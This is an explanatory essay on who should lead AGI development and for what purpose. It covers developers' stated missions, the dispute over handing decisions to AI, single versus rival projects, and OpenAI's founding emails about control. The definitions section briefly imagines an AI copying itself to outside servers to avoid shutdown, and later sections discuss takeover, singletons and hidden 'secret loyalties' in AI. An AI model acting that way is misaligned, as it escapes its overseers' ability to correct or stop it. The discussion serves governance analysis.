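# Who should lead the development of artificial general intelligence, and to what end

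## What AGI is meant to achieve, and why being first might matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their founders have long believed that whoever succeeds first could shape the long-term future. People who take this idea seriously disagree about what to do. Some want one careful project to build AGI on everyone's behalf, while others want to make sure that no single company, state or person ever controls it. Others expect a race whatever anyone does and want a safety-minded developer to lead it, and still others want no race at all.

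### Terms

AGI has no agreed meaning. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis defines it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He proposes testing for it by training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *About* page uses a looser definition still, systems "generally smarter than humans".

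A system that did most jobs better than the people who hold them, but never had an original idea in physics, would count as AGI under the Charter but fail Hassabis's test. Two companies using these different definitions could each honestly claim to have built AGI first. AGI in the broad sense would be, for example, a system that could do any desk job, from tax accounting to particle theory, as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work, such as a system that outperforms every leading mathematician, general and drug designer in their own field.

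The first developer is the person, company or state whose project reaches AGI before any other. A lead is the amount of time by which the front project is ahead of the second. If one company finishes a model in March and its nearest rival matches it in June, the lead is three months. A race, in this debate, is competition in which each developer gives up some safety for speed because rivals might get there first, as when a company cuts two months of testing to two weeks on hearing that a competitor is about to release. OpenAI's founders had this in mind when they wrote in the Charter about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Anthropic uses the same word for nearly the opposite. One of the company values in its *Making AI systems you can rely on* is a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build the safest systems.

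A decisive advantage is a technological superiority large enough to let its holder overrule everyone else. A state whose AI could disable every other country's weapons and communications in an afternoon would have one. If the holder used it to take permanent control, the result would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world order. A singleton could be a world government able to enforce its decisions on every state or a planetary dictator, and the term applies whether the decision-maker is good or bad. In accounts of DeepMind, the word can also mean, more narrowly, a single project that builds AGI for everyone.

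The first developer's success could lead to two different disasters. The first is a loss of control, in which AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can correct it. For example, a research system might copy itself to outside servers to avoid a shutdown and keep pursuing a goal no one gave it. The second is a concentration of power, in which the AI works as intended but lets a few people escape everyone else's checks on their power. A president with an automated army, for example, would no longer need soldiers, who might refuse an order. Having fewer projects should make a loss of control less likely by easing the pressure to cut corners, but it leaves more power with whoever runs the remaining ones. Much of the disagreement over who should lead arises because people differ over which disaster they fear more.

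### What the developers say they want

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its founders used to describe their plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. Hassabis still talks about AI mainly as an instrument of science, calling it "potentially the ultimate tool to advance the frontier of knowledge", and questions about physics, such as what time and gravity are, drew him to the field. He puts curing disease first among the practical benefits, followed by energy, climate and new materials. According to the publisher's summary of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography written with Hassabis's cooperation, his ultimate goal is to unravel the mysteries of biology and theoretical physics and bring about "super-abundance".

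AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates how the second step should work. Hassabis looks for what he calls root node problems, whose solutions open whole branches of research. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. DeepMind then used it to predict the structures of some 200 million proteins, and the results went into a free public database. Hassabis expects human experts to keep supplying the hypotheses for the next decade or so, after which he thinks the systems may become more like collaborators.

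OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, but OpenAI still describes itself on its *About* page as building "safe and beneficial AGI". It also says there that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome, so its stated mission does not require it to be first.

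OpenAI became more specific during 2026 about what it means by "benefits". In *Our principles*, its chief executive contrasted a future in which a handful of companies hold power by controlling superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, and said he wants the second (Altman, 2026). In June's *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed the company's three main goals as an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy with widely shared gains, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that doing so would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

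Anthropic's mission describes a transition and leaves mostly open what should follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, gives the mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". It adds that humanity need not get everything about this transition right so long as it avoids mistakes it cannot recover from. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its share-offering document, gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes another line from the company's filings, about an era in which AI has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" over human undertakings.

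Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe, which is close to DeepMind's goal. Meta's stated goal is closer to OpenAI's, and in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg described it as personal superintelligence for everyone, a system that helps each person pursue their own ends.

All five companies would say they are working for humanity, and such claims are easy to make. But their stated aims differ, and those differences affect how much it matters who is first. If the aim is scientific knowledge, almost any winner will do, provided it publishes its results, as DeepMind did with its protein structures. If the aim is to give individuals more power, it matters most whether the winner gives others real access or keeps the strongest systems to itself. If the aim is to get through a dangerous period safely, almost everything depends on how the winner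 behaves during that period.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The developers also seem to differ on how much people should eventually delegate to AI. The disagreement became public on 25 November 2026, when *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, described a view common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Likewise, they argue, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical.

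Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. A product vision slide several years old, disclosed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Mills also reported Amodei's view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, and a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

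Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in *Newsweek*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of conflating letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting an AI system carry out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length. Amodei pointed to past essays in which he had argued for democratic oversight, but *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times,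 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on handing decisions over.

The report and the denial conflict less than they seem to. The report claims a consensus among unnamed employees, while Amodei denied holding the view himself. Most of the remarks Mills collected are also about particular kinds of work, which fits Amodei's distinction. The passage on distributing resources fits it badly, since allocating resources is a large part of governing, though Amodei offered it as a possibility and not a plan. The distinction is still a good one, and it shows the limits of the self-driving analogy. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the passenger still picks the destination. In politics, people disagree about the goals themselves, so there is no agreed measure of success comparable to a crash rate.

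Rivals publicly took the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman had called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in charge of what comes next. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Musk has been more pessimistic for more than a decade. He has said that humans will become "like pet Labradors" under superintelligence, though he has also backed technology to enhance the human brain so that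 people keep some advantage.

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. He has a point, at least about their plans. OpenAI's first listed goal is an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Anthropic said that Claude already wrote over 90% of its codebase in September. Amodei says developers may need to slow down or stop this kind of work if AI is building the next AI without enough human supervision.

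A less comfortable possibility is that control passes to AI without anyone choosing to hand it over. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, discussed this in a Harvard lecture that became *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Ball told the audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In Ball's account, people accept this future because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball urged the audience to reject it.

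### Why it might matter who is first

Who develops AGI first matters strategically only if AGI arrives, the first developer gains a lasting advantage from it, and that developer's choices then shape what follows for everyone else.

The second premise needs the most explaining, because competitors usually copy a technology leader's advances. The usual argument for it is that AGI can do AI research. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and that ability can be measured in units. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead (2 to the power 3/12), which is too little for either company to overrule the other. If the systems take over the research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable (2 to the power 3). Anthropic appears to take this seriously in its business planning.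 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share-offering document, describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of the company's plan, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Whether leads last long enough to matter is a contested empirical question.

Supporters of a single, careful project accept all three premises but dispute the unstated assumption that there must be several contestants. Hassabis once expected AI to come out of a lab governed by scientists and global leaders, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarizes the journalist Kevin Roose's work on the three chief executives.

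Opponents of any single controller find the second premise plausible enough to fear, so they try to make it false. One way is to found a rival project to keep the leading one from holding AGI alone. Another is to spread access widely, as Altman proposes. Laws and charters might help too, but Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back the spirit of power.

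People who want a safety-minded developer at the front rely most on the first premise. Askell and Carlsmith call Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They need only a weak form of the second premise, because they say commercial success at the frontier already brings influence over policy and industry norms. A company could have that kind of influence in second place. VandeHei attributes a stronger belief to Amodei, that he is building something like the atomic bomb "and must get there before the reckless do", which requires the strong form of the premise.

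Opponents of racing deny that the first premise has to be true, since companies and governments could decide to slow down or stop. Many also deny the third, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, its aims will shape what follows no matter who built it, and the winner gains nothing. Some people inside the leading companies also have doubts about the race. Ball told Berruezo (2026) that "we should not think about AI as a race".

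### Who was at the front in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the strongest AI models at the start of December 2026. Chinese developers had the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these were some months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly survey of the field, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index of capability and three points behind it on another. Google had released new models the same month.

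Such comparisons cover only the models that companies have released. Mills wrote that many in the industry see Anthropic as the leader at the frontier, and Axios had reported a day earlier that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some internal models could safely be released at all. The lead between those internal models is what matters to the three premises, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

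## The case for one careful project

The argument for a single project is mostly that it would have more time to make AGI safe. Suppose a laboratory has built a working AGI but needs another six months to design and test the controls that will keep it doing what its developers intend. If a rival is three months behind, the laboratory must either skip the work or let the rival go first. Without a rival, it could finish the work and lose only the six months. Bostrom uses a six-month delay of this kind in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) to show why a close race is dangerous. Some controls may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can prepare them in advance, and a developer that cannot pause without losing its lead may never build them.

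A project without rivals could also accept a safe system that performs badly. Bostrom imagines safety measures that make an AI run a hundred times slower. A company with competitors would struggle to sell such a system, but a sole developer could use it until researchers found controls that didn't slow it down. Having more developers near the frontier also makes it likelier that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to. Bostrom was discussing whether developers should publish their code and methods, which would bring rivals closer together, but the reasoning applies to anything that shortens a lead.

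The rest of the argument is about who benefits. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom expected collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress, less conflict and a fairer division of the gains. Agreeing on a division may be easier than it sounds, because extra wealth matters less the more a person has, so most people would prefer a guaranteed, comfortable share of an enormous fortune to a small chance of owning all of it. Bostrom also thought it best to agree early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, though few people take such a project seriously at that stage.

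One member of the reading group objected that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would then refuse to share. The only solution this person saw was to tie the parties together so early and thoroughly that none could break away with a system of its own. That is a good reason to want one joint project rather than promises between several projects.

### From one project to a singleton

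Someone could want a single project to build AGI without wanting a singleton to run the world, or the reverse. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces could be a singleton. All singletons can solve problems that a world of independent powers cannot, such as arms races.

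In an example from Bostrom's 2017 paper, it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment, while defending against it remains prohibitively expensive. In a world of many independent powers, somebody will eventually release it by accident, in a war or as part of a blackmail attempt. A singleton could prevent this. AI makes the problem more pressing because superintelligent systems might invent many such technologies in quick succession.

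Bostrom doubts that several AIs built by different developers would keep one another in check, as some people hope. He notes that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that shared the planet with them. AIs built from similar code might also share the same flaw. If a balance between AIs did help, a single developer could create several and make sure they were evenly matched, although they would probably be more alike than AIs from different developers.

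The main danger of a singleton is that it might be bad. When a state ruins its economy, some of its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, and Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanent.

Bostrom suggests that a developer with a long enough lead could use it to bring about a singleton, which could then stop anyone from launching a more dangerous AI. A project given a monopoly for the sake of caution could therefore gain the power to make that monopoly permanent. Supporters of a single project have to say who would decide whether to use that power and who could overrule the decision.

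### Hassabis's plan and the SpaceX meeting

Demis Hassabis also thought that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI, according to Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on creating superintelligence safely. The idea owed something to the Manhattan Project's secret laboratory in New Mexico and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted child who trains on a space station to save humanity. Bostrom's book similarly suggested that an international project might need to be almost completely isolated from the world.

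The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for unhurried work. The United States began it because it feared Germany would build a bomb first, and the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. The project does show that a government can gather most of the leading scientists in a field in one place and keep their work largely secret.

DeepMind never had government backing, and by 2013 it was short of money. *Book Review*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter Millicosm, summarises *The Infinity Machine*'s account of what followed. Musk wanted to buy the company, but Google won the bidding. Hassabis did not fully trust Google with what might become the most powerful technology in history, so he negotiated for an oversight committee to make sure DeepMind's AI was used safely and ethically. He invited Musk to join it, partly to prevent hard feelings over the sale.

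The committee met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others listened to DeepMind's plans. This was perhaps the closest anyone came to governing a single project, since people with the money to start a rival were overseeing the leading laboratory. But the meeting could hardly have settled anything, because Musk was already involved in plans for another laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that on 24 June he had replied "Agree on all" to an outline from Sam Altman. OpenAI announced itself that December, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Hoffman among its backers.

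Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard at the meeting to double-cross him. The June email suggests that the idea for a rival came before the meeting, though this hardly makes Musk a more suitable overseer. The arrangement was also weak because the committee gave potential rivals information about DeepMind without giving them any reason to stay out of the field. The committee did not last, and DeepMind later had to look for other safeguards in its negotiations with Google.

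OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended the remaining hope that a single, safety-minded laboratory would build AGI for everyone, according to the show notes for *The God Machine*, a Hidden Forces podcast interview with Mallaby. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime."

### From the Manhattan Project to CERN

Hassabis also hoped for an international body modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The body would have overseen the final steps to AGI, according to a review of Mallaby's book by Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain in The Wire. The review counts the idea among the many failed attempts to govern AI that the book describes.

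A CERN for AI would be easier to trust than a Manhattan Project, because it would answer to many governments and outsiders could see much of what it did. But it would be harder to keep secret, which matters if a stolen system could do great harm. The more basic problem with the comparison is that an AGI project would need to keep everyone else out, or at least well behind, for the argument about time to work. CERN has never needed to stop anyone else from doing particle physics, because the first laboratory to find a new particle gains prestige but no power over the others.

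Hassabis now describes the obstacles in much the same way. At the AI summit in Paris, he told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement. In April 2026, Fortune quoted him as saying, "We're only one actor in this now", and he counted five or six other leaders besides the Chinese laboratories. He still wanted more international cooperation on safety, but he no longer described a single project.

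Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable and a single effort was never realistic. One reason he gives in the book is that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies. One reviewer was unconvinced, noting that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed to treaties limiting nuclear weapons. The reviewer also noted that, in Mallaby's own account, Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with China.

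The point about Musk and Altman is persuasive. OpenAI's founders acted in 2015 out of distrust of Google and Hassabis, years before Chinese laboratories were close competitors. The nuclear comparison suggests only that governments might have made the race smaller or slower, not that they could have created a single project. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it left five countries holding them, and no treaty has brought the number down to one.

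### One Western project

A more modest version would have one project for the West and leave China to run its own. Davidson and Hadshar examine this idea in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, where "Western" in practice means American. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either would require the US government to be heavily involved, and it might effectively nationalise the resulting project.

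Centralising would reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because it gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

Merging the American projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all the companies' chips might speed up American development. A larger lead would give the United States more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, so speeding up early could mean less racing later. But China might respond by centralising too. If the United States is six months ahead and gains another three by merging its projects, while China gains four by doing the same, the American lead shrinks to five months.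 Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. If the government justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would also find it harder to stop and test at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

The effect on information security is similarly uncertain. The main worry is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could use them to run the model. One project would have fewer separate systems to defend and more help from government security agencies. It would also be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar think centralising would do more to keep the weights from weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than from China, which has great resources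 and would try harder. The government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

Davidson and Hadshar see a much clearer effect on concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, if only because there is one president and a limited number of officials. They worry in particular about secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in an AI to favour its developers or some other small group. These would be easier to install in a project that no independent experts could inspect. A well-designed project could have checks and balances, and could let other companies sell access to its models. But its leaders could change that access policy, whereas a company with competitors has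 to offer good access or lose customers.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is "very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad". Their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. In one design they suggest, a central project would only do the initial training and safety testing of models, and would have to share models close to its best with many private companies. In another, there would still be several projects, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

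Davidson and Hadshar's best guess depends partly on how they compare the two disasters. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) at under 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project, if centralising did make AI safer.

### Does having fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster?

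A reader of the post argued that extra projects add risk even if nobody races. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous ones, and each extra project means more draws. If each project had an independent 10% chance of producing a disastrously misaligned AI, five projects would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of producing at least one. The reader argued that already having a safe AI would not help much, because destroying is easier than protecting. The best policy is therefore to draw as rarely as possible and use any safe AI to improve the odds before drawing again.

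Davidson replied that one responsible project might save the rest. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce experimental evidence of danger strong enough to change how everyone else behaves. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which solve the problem, than one with a two-in-five chance of solving it. If one success is enough, the same kind of arithmetic supports having more projects. If each had an independent 40% chance of success, a single project would fail 60% of the time, but all five would fail only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

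Both calculations overstate how much the number of projects matters, because projects that use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together. The main disagreement is over whether a safe AI in one place can protect people from a dangerous one somewhere else. Davidson thought that safe AIs would outweigh dangerous ones for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world. The reader also doubted that companies would share a solution, because doing so would give valuable secrets to their competitors. If Davidson is right about the reversal, the case for a single project gets stronger as AI improves, but the project's leaders would also have more power to abuse.

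### Who would have to join, and who would have to be trusted

The argument about time works only if everyone able to build AGI either joins the project or cannot compete with it. At the end of 2026, that would have meant bringing in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with Chinese developers only months behind them. A purely Western project could pause only for as long as its lead over the Chinese developers lasted. A worldwide project would need a way to stop anyone who refused to join. Bostrom warned in 2005 that trying to create a singleton by force, against powerful opponents, could be costly and dangerous.

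Rising training costs or government takeovers for national security might centralise development anyway, but Davidson and Hadshar are not convinced that they will. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two companies could each build it and still make a profit. Governments can work closely with several contractors, as they do in defence. If one company looked likely to get too far ahead, regulators could make it sell rivals cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

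Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, argued in a response included in *Superintelligence 28* that a secret international project makes more sense if AGI arrives through a sudden breakthrough than if it takes a long series of small improvements. He also questioned whether safety and performance conflict. If customers want reliable AI, companies may invest in safety out of self-interest, and a monopoly would weaken that incentive.

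Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project with a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice, and a way to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium that many countries formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites. According to the proposal, most of the gains come from meeting both conditions together, but doing so is difficult. The leading country has the least to gain from joining and may insist on terms that leave it in control.

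Bostrom (2025) has since proposed an alternative to a single project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies, with shareholders from around the world, stronger corporate governance and a framework of government rules. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" in an introduction to the paper, and does not claim great confidence in it. But Bostrom judges it more practical and more inclusive than proposals modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is coming soon. Short timelines make caution more urgent but leave less time to negotiate a treaty and build an institution to carry it out.

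Even if everyone joined a single project, they would have to trust the people in charge, and who is in charge can change. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). Anyone who had backed a single DeepMind project because they trusted Hassabis would have found someone else running it before AGI arrived.

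## The case against any single controller

OpenAI's founders thought that neither Hassabis nor anyone else should have sole control of AGI, and that the way to prevent this was to build a rival. Their emails from 2015 to 2018, most of which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, show how they came to this view and how hard they found it to act on.

### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and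 the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if it worked.

Even if AI is inevitable, Google could still be a perfectly good company to build it, and Altman's message gave no reason to think otherwise. Musk did have a reason. Fortune (2026) reported that, when testifying in 2026, he traced OpenAI's founding to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". Page apparently meant that Musk favoured humans over digital minds.

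In the outline that Musk approved that June, Altman proposed that the first general AI serve individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". But he wanted only five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. As checks, whoever ran the laboratory would probably stay off the governing board, and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. But the outline mentioned no way for anyone outside the group to overrule or replace the five.

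Musk's fear of DeepMind grew after OpenAI launched. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of succeeding was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three. A few days later, while arguing for higher salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he prepared a reply to a journalist in which he said he and his co-founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI's power.

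PC Gamer asks whether the founders distrusted Hassabis himself or just didn't want Google to control AGI. A third possibility is that they objected to any single controller. Putting Musk in charge of a rival might have resolved an objection to Hassabis or Google, but an objection to single control applied to Musk as well. For two years the founders used these arguments interchangeably and didn't have to choose between them.

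In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired* explaining how a counterweight was supposed to work. If many AI agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. That requires rough equality, so OpenAI would have to keep up with Google.

### Who would control the counterweight

Keeping up was expensive. Musk had seen this before the launch, when he insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told him that a competitive laboratory now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July Sutskever asked to expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and guessed that the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion in total.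 OpenAI (2024) published these messages in its account of the dispute. OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit and chose which messages to include, but it reproduced many of the emails at length.

The founders doubted that donations would cover such sums. On 21 July Brockman sketched a path in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company making AI and hardware, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". So the people building OpenAI as a counterweight thought it might itself become something like the Manhattan Project.

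Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares in the for-profit company and the job of chief executive. In late August Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, recorded Brockman and Sutskever's concerns. They would accept Musk having close to full control for two or three years if he put in the time. Their one firm condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI once it existed. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

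Musk's terms of 13 September show why they wanted more than a promise from him. Investors in the first round, which he would dominate, would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would fill three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. Once the board grew to sixteen, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes.

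But Musk also wanted every new director to have the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, an appointment would need six votes, so any two directors could block it. Musk's four directors could therefore have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as they liked. The terms didn't require him to give up control, though he may well have meant to. He thought good boards rarely fight over individual votes, and he described the scheme as approximate.

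A week later, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted that they had almost committed to it without seriously considering who would be in control if they succeeded, because thinking about success had seemed hubristic. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They pointed out that he feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship and that they feared it too, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

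Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. This seems right, and it's a problem for anyone who expects staff to restrain a leader by threatening to quit. The threat is strong while a laboratory depends on a few scientists, but it weakens as the laboratory approaches AGI and may be almost worthless once AI does most of the research.

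In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning that they couldn't tell what he was trying to achieve. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and why his reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. They faulted themselves, too, for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years make them less willing to argue about control.

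Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The plan failed in January 2018, again over money. Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting its computers, and suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". Musk agreed. He thought the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small even with Tesla's money, but that it "just isn't zero". According to OpenAI, the team didn't want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February.

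Musk's position can be defended only while Google's rival stays roughly level with it. During that time, the rival can stop Google from ruling the world without having a fair constitution, just as a dictatorship can be a useful ally against a more powerful one. If the rival pulls ahead, it becomes the single controller that its founders wanted to prevent, and it's much easier to agree limits on its leader before that happens. Musk's exit in February 2018 also removed an internal check. Sutskever and Brockman had credited Altman with acting as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and of the two men, only Altman remained.

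### What the trial added

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning OpenAI into a business, and he accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early corporate investor, of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages paid to charity, the for-profit structure undone and Altman removed from the board.

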